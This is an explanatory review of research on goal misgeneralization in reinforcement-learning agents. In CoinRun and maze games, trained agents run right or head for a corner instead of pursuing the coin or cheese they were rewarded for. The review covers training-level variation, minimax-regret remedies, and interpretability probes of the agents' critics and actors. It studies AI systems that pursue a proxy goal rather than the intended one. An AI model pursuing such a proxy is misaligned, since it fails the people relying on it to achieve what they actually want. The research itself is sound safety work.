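Koch and colleagues suggest that agents learned to run right because it is simple in terms of actions, since the agent just moves as far right as it can. Some indirect support comes from agents that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained without any image. These agents still got about half the possible reward in ordinary levels, so running and jumping to the right can earn reward before a network has learned to recognize anything. Even an agent that seeks the coin has to run right until the coin appears, and whatever else it learns in order to seek the coin earns no extra reward in training.

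But the coin is also visually simple. It is a yellow object on the screen, and Koch and colleagues say the agent could have identified the goal by such a feature. Running right is the simpler rule for choosing buttons, but less obviously the simpler rule for interpreting the image.

The maze experiment is a problem for the action-based explanation. The mouse whose cheese had always been in the top right corner kept going to that corner, and the team explained this in the same way. In a comment under jbkjr and Langosco's post, adamShimi objected that getting to the corner of a maze feels much more complex than always moving right. A mouse has to find its way around walls, so it can't keep moving in one direction.

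He granted that the corner only has to be simpler than the cheese, but he thought a small difference in simplicity might take fewer well-chosen examples to overcome than a large one. On that view CoinRun is puzzling, because the difference looks large there, but moving the coin in a small share of training levels had a large effect.

In both cases, the agent favored a fixed place over a visible object. That describes the results better than "simple actions" does, but it doesn't explain them.

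*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a forum post about a discussion between two summer-school participants, Julian and Stefan, suggests why training might favor simpler goals. They guess that a network needs fewer neurons to encode "go to the end of the level" than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". A goal that fixes fewer of the network's parameters leaves more of them free, so more networks pursue it. In a space of three parameters, for example, fixing one leaves a surface of solutions, while fixing two leaves only a line. Training that starts at a random point is more likely to reach the surface.

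The two participants call these ideas guesses and say they had no time for experiments. They suggest, for example, setting random parts of a network to random values, on the theory that a complex goal would break more easily than a simple one.

One commenter thought that the order in which an agent learns things might matter more than how many solutions there are. An example in the post fits this idea. In a game about chopping trees, agents at first chopped whatever they found. Trees grew back more slowly when few remained, so this reduced the agents' reward, and training eventually taught them to stop when few trees were left. In ordinary CoinRun, ignoring the coin doesn't reduce reward, so an agent that starts by running right has no reason to change.

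### Easier features and more frequent feedback

Koch and colleagues also list the difficulty of predicting the true reward as a factor. If a network can predict the proxy easily but can hardly predict the true reward without the proxy, they expect it to learn the proxy. They add that a larger network might fail less often because it could model the true reward better. In CoinRun, the tall wall at the end of a level fills more of the image than the coin does, and tests of the network's inner workings suggest that the critic responds more strongly to the wall. But this stronger response may be a result of the agent learning to run right rather than the cause. A test with a larger coin or a less conspicuous wall would be more informative.

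Koch and colleagues also expect a proxy to have an advantage if it gives frequent feedback while the true reward is rare. They illustrate this with human evolution. People generally don't try to maximize the number of their descendants, but they do pursue food, friendship and love, which used to go together with having descendants and which come up far more often.

The coin pays out once per level, whereas an agent can make progress to the right at almost every step. The game doesn't pay for that progress, so any frequent feedback has to come through the critic. For an agent that reliably reaches the coin in 150 steps, an accurate critic's estimate climbs from 8.6 at the start to 10 at the end. If the agent wastes the first step standing still, that step has an advantage of

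0.999 × 8.6 − 8.6 ≈ −0.009

which is a small push against standing still, long before the coin comes into view.

This helps explain how an agent learns to run right, but it explains less well why the agent ignores a coin it can see. An agent that seeks the coin would get the same push, because in training the coin is always to the right. And a goal of reaching the end of the level is satisfied no more often than a goal of touching the coin, since each is satisfied only once.

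No one has directly tested these explanations in CoinRun. Koch and colleagues left the factors they listed to future work. A direct test would keep the reward ambiguous and change one factor at a time, for example by building levels that wind back and forth, so that holding the right button no longer works.

### What other mazes show about competing cues

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) studied the competition between colour and shape more thoroughly in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained more than 1,000 agents in a small version of the maze where the original team's mouse had chosen a yellow gem over a red line. They first found that, in the original maze, shrinking the image for the agent made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects to remove this difference, and the first agent they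 trained to reach a yellow line still preferred the yellow gem.

The researchers then trained 100 agents that differed only in their seed. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many chose it and others chose the gem. The agents had apparently not learned "yellow" as people understand it. A network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and green channels. An agent that had learned to find its goal through the green channel could also find a green line.

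In agents trained on plain black backgrounds, the preference between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in the preference between the yellow gem and the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the choice of color channel is arbitrary and that retraining with a different random seed can change it.

All ten CoinRun seeds gave the same result, but ten are too few to reliably reveal rare exceptions. Of the 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line, only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one in 500 CoinRun agents learned to seek the coin, a ten-seed experiment would almost certainly miss them.

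In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) measured the strength of different cues more systematically. Their agents learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some were then trained with another object. Afterwards, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects.

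Their set-up differs from CoinRun in ways that affect what it can explain:

| | CoinRun, original experiment | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Platform levels with saws, enemies and chasms | Mazes of 8 × 8 squares, without enemies |
| View | Part of the level, 64 × 64 pixels | The whole maze, 128 × 128 pixels |
| Actions | 15 button combinations | 4 moves |
| Place of the goal in training | Always the right-hand end | Random |
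| Reward | 10 for the coin | 1 for the goal, −0.1 for every other step |
| Discount rate | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| Length of training | 200 million steps | 3 million steps per stage |
| Training seeds | 10 | 1 for each training sequence |
| Competing cues | Place and appearance | Colour and shape |

Because the goal was at a random place, these agents could not succeed by heading for a fixed spot. The study therefore can't show why CoinRun agents learned to go to the coin's usual place rather than to recognize the coin by its appearance. It does show that agents' choices can follow a consistent order even when the reward doesn't determine them. Brown and Young used three quarters of the object pairs to give each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. The scores predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties.

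Shape usually mattered more than colour. Brown and Young modelled an object's value as the sum of the values of its colour and shape, with some cues gaining value faster than others during training. Among the cues that agents had trained on, the fitted strengths were 8.9 for a cross, 6.1 each for a ring and a plus sign, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for a diamond and 1.6 for black. Black was also the colour of the maze walls, so it was a poor guide to the goal.

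The model also has a number *K* for each pair of cues, which describes how training on one affects the value of the other. If all values start at zero, the share of the trained object's value that passes to a new object is

sum of *K* over the pairs (new cue, trained cue) ÷ sum of *K* over the pairs (trained cue, trained cue)

For an agent trained on a red cross, the sum is 12.6 for the red cross itself and 7.9 for a blue cross, or 63% as much. A red ring gets only 25%. After training on a red diamond, a red ring gets 47% and a blue diamond 42%, so colour counts slightly more than shape. The real agents differed in the same direction. The one trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects.

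Even within one set of mazes, agents do not always favour shape over colour. Their preference for place over appearance may depend just as much on the particular place and object, and the evidence for it in the original experiments comes from CoinRun and one maze. Brown and Young attribute the advantage of shape to the type of image-processing network they used, and note that they tested only one network design and one training algorithm.

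Their two-stage agents offer some support for the commenter who stressed the order of learning. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent that trained only on the red cross. The first agent could already reach the cross by following red, so the second stage strengthened its preference for red rather than for crosses. But order had a fairly small effect overall. A version of the model that ignored order picked the preferred object in 87.1% of pairs, compared with 87.7% for the full model.

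Something similar could happen in CoinRun, because once running right reliably brings the agent to the coin, it has little left to gain by learning what the coin looks like. This remains a hypothesis, since Brown and Young saw the effect when they changed the goal between stages, and CoinRun agents have the same goal throughout. Researchers could test it by training an agent first on levels with scattered coins and then on ordinary ones. If early habits persist, the agent should still turn aside for a moved coin after the second stage, even though that stage didn't reward it for doing so.

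## How much variation in the coin's position removed the failure

In ordinary CoinRun the coin never moves, so an agent can earn the same reward by running right as by looking for the coin. Moving the coin in some of the training levels means the two behaviours can earn different rewards. Two teams tried this and found that modest variation greatly reduced the failure, although they varied different things.

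### Moving the coin in a small share of levels

Langosco and colleagues trained several agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was at a random spot. They then tested every agent on levels where the coin was always at a random spot. Agents trained with random placement in just 2% of levels were much better at pursuing the coin, and larger shares improved this further.

Although only 2 per cent of the training levels (2,000 of 100,000) have a moved coin, they give an agent a fair amount of practice. If an attempt takes about 100 steps, an agent makes some 2 million attempts in 200 million steps, about 40,000 of them on levels with a moved coin.

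The team plotted the failure rates but did not give the numbers. In a comment on jbkjr and Langosco's post, a reader, adamShimi, read the graph as showing that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels cut the frequency of the failure to a third. The team did not confirm this in the comments or answer his question about why capability failures had risen.

The rise in capability failures reduced the agents' gain, since the 2021 graph counted both kinds of failure on the same levels. As an invented example, suppose wall failures fell from 45% to 15% while capability failures rose from 5% to 10%. The agent would then collect the coin in 75% of levels, up from 50%. If capability failures had stayed at 5%, it would have collected the coin in 80%.

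*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* says the 2% share was enough to prevent the failure in CoinRun. The original team's wording was weaker, and if adamShimi read the graph correctly, a third of the failures remained. The same paper notes that the original team tested no share between zero and 2%, so their results don't show whether 1% or 0.1% would have helped as much.

### Moving the coin a short way

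Shah and colleagues at DeepMind varied how far from the end of the level the coin could be by setting the start of its range of positions. With a start of 80%, the game is equally likely to place the coin at 80%, 90% or 100% of the level's length. With a start of 100%, the coin is always at the end, as in the ordinary game.

They trained agents on different ranges of coin positions, tested each agent on different ranges, and arranged the average rewards in a grid. An agent has to extrapolate when the test range is wider than its training range, but meets only familiar positions when the test range lies inside it.

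Agents trained with coins in the last 20% of the level coped with coins anywhere in it, which required extrapolation. If the widest test range runs from 0% to 100%, it contains 11 possible positions, and the agent had met only three of them, so the coin was in a new position in about 73% of the test levels. An agent that had only learned to search the last fifth of the level would have run past many of those coins. In randomly selected videos, the agent collects the coin and still dodges monsters and obstacles.

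But the extrapolation is easier than it looks from the percentages. The agent starts at the far left, so nearly every coin is ahead of it, and a coin at 30% comes into view from the right just as a coin at 80% does. The agent has to make the same sort of detour earlier in the level. The grid provides little evidence about whether it would turn back for a coin it had already passed.

The two experiments are easy to confuse because both teams got a large effect from what sounds like a small change:

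| | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the team varied | Share of levels with a random coin | Range of possible coin positions |
| Where a moved coin could be in training | Any accessible spot | Within the chosen range |
| Variation that had a large effect | 2% of levels | Last 20% of the level |
| Training levels with the coin away from the end, at that setting | About 2% | About 67% |
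| Measure | Failure rates | Average reward out of 10 |

The DeepMind agents trained with the coin moved only slightly, but in two levels out of three, while the original agents trained with coins that could be far from the end in only one level out of 50. Neither team tried moving the coin slightly in just a few levels, which would have been a harder test of how little variation is enough.

### How little an agent lost by ignoring the coin

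In the original sweep, very little reward was at stake. An agent that just runs right touches about 59% of randomly placed coins by accident, going by the result of Armstrong and colleagues, and so misses 41%. If 2% of levels have a random coin, its average loss per level is

10 × 0.02 × 0.41 ≈ 0.08

points out of a possible 10. Even that is probably too high, because the 41% includes levels in which the agent died or got stuck, and a coin-seeker would fail in some of those too.

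An agent would lose about as much by reaching the coin eight steps late in every level (about half a second at human speed), since 0.999^8 ≈ 0.992. Cobbe and colleagues' deeper agents failed on roughly 2% of new levels, which lowered their average score by 0.2 points, more than twice the loss from an eight-step delay.

The same sum for the DeepMind agents gives a much larger loss:

10 × 0.67 × 0.41 ≈ 2.7

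This assumes that a right-running agent also misses 41% of the coins near the end of a level, which nobody has measured. But the loss would be well above 0.08 points even if the agent missed far fewer. The 2% share's effect on what the agents learned is therefore more surprising than the effect of DeepMind's variation.

### Why a small loss might be enough

Nobody has tested why the 2% share had such a large effect, so the explanations here are conjecture.

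One possible explanation is that the other 98% of levels reward running right and seeking the coin equally, so they give an agent no reason to ignore a coin. Even a weak incentive to seek coins could then build up over 40,000 attempts. If seeking coins made the agent slower or clumsier in ordinary levels, that disadvantage could easily outweigh a loss of 0.08 points.

The average also hides how strong the push is at the moment that matters. Suppose the character bumps into a moved coin 100 steps before it would have reached the end. A critic that expects the coin in its usual place estimates the remaining reward at 10 × 0.999^100 ≈ 9.05. The agent gets 10 points at once and the episode ends, so the action that touched the coin has an advantage of

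10 − 9.05 = +0.95

That is about as much as for clearing the saw in the earlier example explaining the critic. The image also shows a coin in the middle of a level, where ordinary levels never have one. The network could learn a new response to such images without changing much of how it responds to other images.

Levels with a moved coin may also make up a larger share of the training steps than of the levels. PPO learns from stored time steps, and an agent that misses the coin and survives plays on until step 1,000. In a set of 100 levels, two of them with a moved coin, the 98 ordinary levels take about 9,800 steps. In the other two, the agent misses 0.82 coins on average, which takes 820 steps if it always runs out of time, and the remaining attempts add roughly 120. Moved-coin levels then supply about 9% of the steps, over four times their share of the levels. But most of those steps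 would show the character jumping at a bare wall, so the critic might mainly learn from them to assign a low value to a wall without a coin.

These explanations must be incomplete, because small amounts of variation did not work as well in other games. In their maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and trained agents with regions of size 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But agents still relied on the corner unless the region was quite large, which the team found somewhat surprising.

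In DeepMind's experiment, the range also began at the usual place and widened, but in CoinRun a range of one fifth was enough to remove the failure. A mouse that heads for the corner and looks for the cheese from there might lose only a few steps when the region is small, so training would do little to change its behavior. In CoinRun, an agent that overshoots may have to climb back to a platform, which takes longer. No experiment has tested whether this explains the difference.

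### Why average reward can neglect rare levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* looked more closely at small shares of levels with a moved coin and tested a way of giving these rare levels more weight. Its theorem on average scores shows that ordinary training can end with an agent that still neglects them. In the CoinRun example, running right lowers the average score by only 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an agent that runs right may count as fully trained if training ends within 0.01 of the best possible average.

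Their alternative uses regret, which measures how far an agent falls short of what was possible in a given level:

regret = best expected score any policy could get in the level − expected score of this policy

An agent that runs right has no regret in an ordinary CoinRun level if it reaches the coin as quickly as possible. If the coin is on a ledge and the agent runs past it, its regret is all the points it could have earned from the coin, or about 9 for a coin 100 steps from the start. If walls make the coin unreachable, the agent scores zero but has no regret, because the best policy also scores zero.

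Training for minimax expected regret pits the agent against an adversary, a program that chooses the levels. The adversary looks for the mix of levels that maximizes the agent's average regret, and the agent learns to make that maximum as small as possible. An ideal adversary facing an agent that runs right would choose only levels in which the agent misses the coin. The agent would then lose about 9 points per level by ignoring the coin, instead of 0.08, however rare such levels were in the original mix.

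The researchers prove that this protects the agent from goal misgeneralization if training works well enough. The argument has three steps:

1. If the agent can see the whole level, a single policy could in principle play every level perfectly. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero.
2. Suppose training finds a policy whose worst-case regret is at most 0.05. Its regret is then at most 0.05 in any other mix of levels too, including the one it meets after training.
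3. Regret is the distance from the best possible score, so the policy scores within 0.05 of the best in that new mix.

The argument doesn't use the share of training levels that separate the goals. The researchers also show the converse, that any policy that scores within 0.05 of the best in every possible mix must have a worst-case regret within 0.05 of the minimum.

The first step fails in CoinRun because the agent sees only part of the level. If the coin is on the upper path of a fork in one level and on the lower path in another, and is out of view in both, no policy can choose correctly in both levels, so some regret is unavoidable. The researchers extend their proof to such games by adding an allowance for this regret, but a large allowance weakens the guarantee.

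When the researchers had the adversary choose the levels with the lowest scores, the method failed badly because an impossible level always has a low score. In a maze game where about 18% of the ordinary levels were unsolvable, unsolvable levels came to make up around 80% of the adversary's collection in most training runs. The agents did poorly even in levels where the proxy and the intended goal agreed. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because an impossible level has zero regret.

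### What happened in the maze games

The researchers did not train agents on CoinRun. They built three games in mazes of 13 by 13 squares, and in each they varied the share of training levels that separated the goals from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested the agents on levels that mostly separated the goals. Ordinary training drew fresh levels from a fixed mix and did well only above a certain share:

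| Game | Intended objective | Proxy | Share at which ordinary training coped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below those shares, the agents still played well in levels where the intended and proxy goals coincided. They also scored highly on the proxy goal in levels where the two differed, so this was goal misgeneralization rather than a capability failure.

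The 10% figures suggest that the 2% result in CoinRun is not a general rule. They don't show that CoinRun is unusually easy to correct, because the training also differed. The maze agents had a learning rate of 0.00005, a tenth of the rate in the original CoinRun experiment, and in the two cheese games they also had a smaller incentive to vary their actions. Their episodes ended after 128 steps, so levels in which they missed the cheese couldn't take up as much of the training.

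The researchers used two existing methods for regret-based training. In the simpler one, robust prioritized level replay, the program repeatedly draws new levels, lets the agent play them and estimates the agent's regret. It keeps a collection of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent only on those. If a mouse runs to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere, levels of that kind accumulate in the collection. Once the mouse learns to fetch the cheese, its regret in those levels falls and other levels can replace them.

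The more advanced method, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of the levels it has just used for training. It might add a wall or move the mouse's starting point, and it keeps the copy if the estimated regret is high. In the main experiments, these edits never turned a level where the goals agreed into one where they differed, but ACCEL could make many more levels with misplaced cheese from a single one.

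Copying makes a big difference when levels that separate the goals are extremely rare. ACCEL draws about 1.6 million new levels in a run of 200 million training steps, by a rough count from the published settings. If 0.001% of those levels separated the goals, there would be only about 16 of them.

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method succeeded at a share of 1%, where ordinary training failed. ACCEL did best when the researchers gave it exact regret values, which they calculated by using a separate program to find the best possible score in each level. With these values, it succeeded in all three games at every share above zero, down to 0.001%.

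Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible score, which nobody knows in most problems. The practical version of the method instead uses the highest score the agent has achieved in that level. This works badly if the agent has never done well there, because its estimated regret is then small. In Keys and Chests, where an agent seldom gets a high score by luck in the levels that separate the goals, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

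The researchers tested one agent from each training setup on 122 levels that differed only in where the cheese was. Agents from better methods, or with larger shares of separating levels, handled more positions, but some still failed at certain ones. A good average over random positions can hide these failures, and the same could be true of a CoinRun agent that collects most of its moved coins.

Regret-based training took about 80 minutes per run in the two cheese games, compared with 40 for ordinary training, because estimating regret requires playing extra levels. In Cheese on a Dish, longer ordinary training helped at a share of 0.1%, where the agents gradually stopped following the proxy as training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training helped less than 200 million steps with most of the regret-based methods.

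### Knowing what to vary

All these remedies depend on levels in which following the proxy doesn't achieve the intended goal. The researchers could easily make such levels in CoinRun because they already suspected that the agent might ignore the coin, and they could change the game to move it. A designer who hadn't thought of the coin's position might have varied the backgrounds, platforms and enemies instead. The ordinary game already varies all of those, and agents trained on it still ran past the coin.

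Regret-based training relaxes this requirement a little. The designer doesn't have to know the proxy or pick out the important levels, since the adversary can find them. But the adversary can only use levels that the game can produce. In ordinary CoinRun the coin is at the end of every level, so an agent that runs right as well as possible has no regret for the adversary to find. In a further experiment, ACCEL succeeded in the maze games with a starting share of zero, but only after the researchers gave it edits that could, for instance, move the cheese.

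The method also needs a reward that is correct in the unusual levels, as CoinRun's is. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* acknowledges that in practice a reward may be wrong in those rare cases, and training more on them would then teach the agent the wrong behavior.

The feature that needs to vary can be harder to think of than the position of a coin. In another game by Shah and colleagues, an agent collects apples and needs shields only while monsters are around. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone, but agents trained on 100-step episodes did not. The designers had to vary the episode length to prevent the failure.

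Shah and colleagues think a core difficulty is anticipating every relevant kind of variation before a system is used. Outside a game, many conditions stay the same throughout training, and their examples include the absence of a pandemic and of a major world war. A designer can't vary all of these conditions the way they can vary the coin's position.

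## What the agent responds to, and whether it has a goal

DeepMind's agents, trained with the coin always at the end, scored about the same whether or not they could see a moved coin. Either their networks didn't detect the coin, or they detected it and the agents didn't act on it. Researchers have tried to find out which happens in agents like these by looking inside the networks and changing the scenery at the end of the level.

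### A coin detector in an ordinary agent

In 2020, a year before the moved-coin experiment, Jacob Hilton and four colleagues published a study of an agent they had trained on the 2018 version of CoinRun. After about 2 billion training steps, the agent failed only one level in 200. The researchers wanted to know which objects in the image raised or lowered the critic's estimate.

The network had five image-processing layers. In the third, the researchers found features, which are patterns of activity that respond to a recognizable kind of object. To measure each feature's contribution to the estimate, they used a method called integrated gradients. It raises the layer's activity from zero to the level that the image actually produces, in ten equal steps. At each step it measures how strongly the estimate depends on each part of the layer, and then it adds up the results. The contributions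 sum (approximately) to

(estimate for this image) − (estimate with the layer at zero)

so the method divides the whole difference among the things on the screen.

One feature responded to coins and usually raised the critic's estimated chance of finishing the level, while saws and enemies usually lowered it. At one point the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as a coin.

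The critic only predicts reward, so this apparent interest in the coin doesn't show that the agent wants it. In ordinary levels, a visible coin and a long wall at the end of the level are equally good signs that reward is near. Hilton and his colleagues gave a small example. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both networks would give the same estimates in ordinary levels, but a coin on its own would raise the first network's estimate by 1 point and the second's by 3.

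The researchers checked two of their features by editing the network. When they removed the feature for saws, the share of levels the agent lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and its other failures hardly changed. When they instead made the saws invisible and used the unedited network, the share was 32.20%, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting saws. They made a similar edit for enemies moving left but not for coins.

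Hiding the saws therefore greatly harmed this agent's performance, while hiding the coin barely affected DeepMind's agent. These were different agents, but the contrast suggests that a CoinRun agent makes good use of what it sees when its survival depends on it.

### The same agent with the coin moved

jbkjr and Langosco saw Hilton's published agent run past coins that had been moved. When they repeated the analysis of the critic on the altered levels, the coin generally no longer contributed positively to the critic's estimate.

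One feature had detected coins in ordinary levels, but in the altered levels several features responded to them, some in combination with saws or coloured ground. None seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings. jbkjr and Langosco called these results somewhat inconclusive. The network was sensitive to the coin in some way, but they couldn't tell exactly how.

Hilton raised several cautions in a reply to their post. His agent had learned on the 2018 game, but the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the speed squares, so the coin's position was not the only thing that had changed. The missing squares could matter for the coin in particular, because in the 2020 study the coin feature also responded to the speed square when the character was running right at full speed.

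He also pointed out that jbkjr and Langosco had used the altered levels both to select the most important features and to measure their contributions. If the coin feature still contributed a little, it might have been too weak to be selected. He suggested selecting the features on ordinary levels and then measuring them on the altered ones.

Hilton thought that even a real drop in the coin's contribution could have two causes. The early layers might respond less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, meaning that the network partly fails to recognize it. Or the later layers might give that response less weight, meaning that the network recognizes the coin but the coin has less effect on the critic's output. Hilton guessed that both were happening.

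jbkjr and Langosco got a clearer result by plotting the critic's estimate through one whole episode with a moved coin. The estimate may have reacted to the coin, but it rose far more when the right-hand wall came near. The reader adamShimi asked whether they had tried this with more than one episode, and the 2022 paper reported a larger test.

### Coin, wall or direction

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's average estimate over 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. Whether a coin was visible made no significant difference at any stage.

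The images from the end of the level are the most informative. With a discount rate of 0.999 and certain survival, a coin ten steps away is worth about 9.9 points to the agent, and an unseen coin at the end of an ordinary level, 100 steps away, is worth about 9.05. Even a perfect critic would raise its estimate by less than a point when a coin appeared in the middle of a level, and an average over varied images could miss part of that increase. At the end wall, the estimates with and without a coin should differ greatly, because a critic that had learned that reward comes from the coin would give a low estimate when there was no coin beside the wall. This critic did not give a low estimate there.

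The team also made gradient maps, which show how much the critic's estimate would change if each pixel changed slightly. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, and sometimes enemies and saws. Langosco and colleagues ignored whether a pixel raised or lowered the estimate, because the direction was often hard to interpret. For instance, saws sometimes seemed to raise it. They concluded only that the wall appeared more important than the coin, which might still matter somewhat. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the image, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if the coin disappeared, which the 950 images test more directly.

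These results describe only the critic. The actor might also have been heading for the wall, or it might just have been moving right. Ordinary levels can't separate these, because the wall stops the character in either case. The team therefore built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through:

| What the actor pursues | Expected with a moved coin | Expected with a passable wall |
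|---|---|---|
| The coin | Turns aside for the coin | The wall makes no difference |
| The wall | Runs past the coin and stays at the wall | Stays at the wall or comes back to it |
| Moving right | Runs past the coin until the wall stops it | Goes through and keeps going |
| *What happened* | *Usually ran past the coin* | *Went through in all 114 cases* |

The agent reached the passable wall in 114 episodes and kept going right every time. If it had a 3% chance of stopping or turning back in each episode, the probability of it never doing so in 114 episodes would be 0.97^114, or about 3%. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. An actor that sought the situations its critic rated highest would have stayed there.

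Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", since the critic had substituted the wall for the coin and the actor had substituted a direction for the wall. They attribute the difference to the actor and critic having different inductive biases, although both use the same image-processing network. Their different tasks could plausibly explain it. The critic has to predict future reward, which depends on how near the end is, so a landmark at the end is useful. The actor only has to choose a button, and in training a button that moved the character right was nearly always a good choice. The actor was also never trained on situations where the character was past the wall.

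Showing that a critic responds to the right thing wouldn't show that the agent pursues it, because the agent could be pursuing something else. Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralization could happen even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation.

The actor moves the character through the wall when the wall is passable, so the wall is not the actor's destination. The actor might be trying to get as far right as possible, or it might press right out of habit. This result doesn't show which, because both would take the character through the wall.

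### Does the actor detect the coin?

Trinh and colleagues studied the agent that could hand over to a supervisor. They looked for signs of the coin in the penultimate layer of its actor network, whose activity the final layer turns into a probability for each button. They hoped this activity would reveal a misplaced coin as soon as it appeared.

Trinh and colleagues used Deep SVDD, a program that learns what normal data look like and gives higher scores to data that differ from it. They trained it on the layer's activity in ordinary levels, then used it to score that activity in levels with moved coins. The agent asked for help when the score was high. They found no correlation between these requests and a coin appearing in the middle of a level, and the method did about as well as asking for help at random moments.

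They then trained two programs directly on the moved-coin levels to decide, at every step, whether the agent or the supervisor should act. One program received the game image, and the other received only the agent's penultimate layer. The table shows how often each gave control to the supervisor.

| What the program saw | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's penultimate layer | 6.1% | 13.4% |

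The program that saw the image consistently called in the supervisor when a coin appeared in the middle of the level. The program that saw the agent's internal state tended to call near ledges, where many of the moved coins were. Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin.

That goes further than the evidence. The second program was trained to score points, and ledges may have been such a good guide that it never learned to use a fainter trace of the coin. Its two rates also differ by more than a factor of two, which could be due to where the coins and ledges were placed or to some information about the coin. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier to tell from the layer's activity whether a coin is on the screen.

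Trinh and colleagues also suggest that PPO fails to capture parts of the world that don't immediately matter for reward. But PPO agents trained with a few randomly placed coins did pursue them, so the cause seems to lie more in the training levels than in the algorithm.

If the penultimate layer really does lack information about the coin, that wouldn't contradict the 2020 study. Hilton found the coin feature in a much earlier layer, and he was analyzing the critic. A network could detect the coin early and lose that information before choosing a button. But the two studies used different agents, and no one has traced information about the coin through all the layers of a single agent.

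More recent studies have added little about coins. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used maps of important pixels and other methods to examine five CoinRun agents, including one trained with PPO. But each agent trained on only 10 levels for 1 million steps, far less than in the original experiment. Hilton and colleagues had found that even with 100 training levels, an agent's features became hard to interpret and focused on irrelevant background objects. Results from 10 levels are therefore a poor guide to agents that learned to run to the right in unfamiliar levels.

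Other researchers studied the original team's maze-running mouse. *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023) collects several of these studies, including one in which researchers added a "top-right vector" to make the mouse go to the top right. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) also examines pretrained maze agents. The mouse had to get around walls to reach a corner, so its network may work quite differently from that of an agent that mostly presses right.

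### Two definitions of a misgeneralized goal

When jbkjr and Langosco attributed a behavioral objective to the CoinRun agent, they were taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. This means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals because doing so helps predict its behavior. They left a formal definition to later work, and the 2022 paper supplied one.

Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, which is the record of what happened in an episode. One explanation is that a goal-seeking agent produced it, and the other is that a "device" did, meaning a fixed policy that wasn't optimized for any goal. Each explanation is a mixture of many possibilities:

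p_agent(τ) = Σ over goals R of p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ over devices d of p(τ | d) × η(d)

Here p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce the trajectory, and η(R) is the weight given to R before seeing the trajectory. The second line applies the same calculation to devices. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new setting is low and p_agent is larger than p_device on average over its trajectories there. The formula for p_agent can then be used to identify the likely goal, because the weight of each R after seeing the trajectory is proportional to p(τ | R) × η(R).

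The researchers computed this only in a 20-by-20 grid. The possible goals were the squares that the character could reach, weighted equally. A device chose one of four moves based on whether the square in front of it was empty, a wall, the start or the goal. Agents and devices could also make some random moves. The team generated the trajectories by rule to imitate four kinds of behavior, rather than taking them from trained agents, and modelled the misgeneralizing behavior on the mouse in the maze experiment.

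| Generated behavior | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability that it was an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from a new starting point | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number in the first two columns means a better explanation. For the misgeneralizing trajectories the difference is 15.9, so the goal-seeking agents explain them about 8 million (e^15.9) times better than the devices do. The definition thus distinguished a character that heads for the wrong place from one that moves aimlessly.

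But it could easily give a different answer for a character that only moves right. Suppose the character walks straight across an empty grid of this size, from the left edge to the right edge. A goal-seeker would go all the way across only if its goal were in the last column, which has 20 of the 400 squares, or 5%. A quarter of the devices move right whenever the square ahead is empty. If agents and devices follow their rules equally reliably, the devices explain the walk at least five times better, so the walk wouldn't count as goal-directed.

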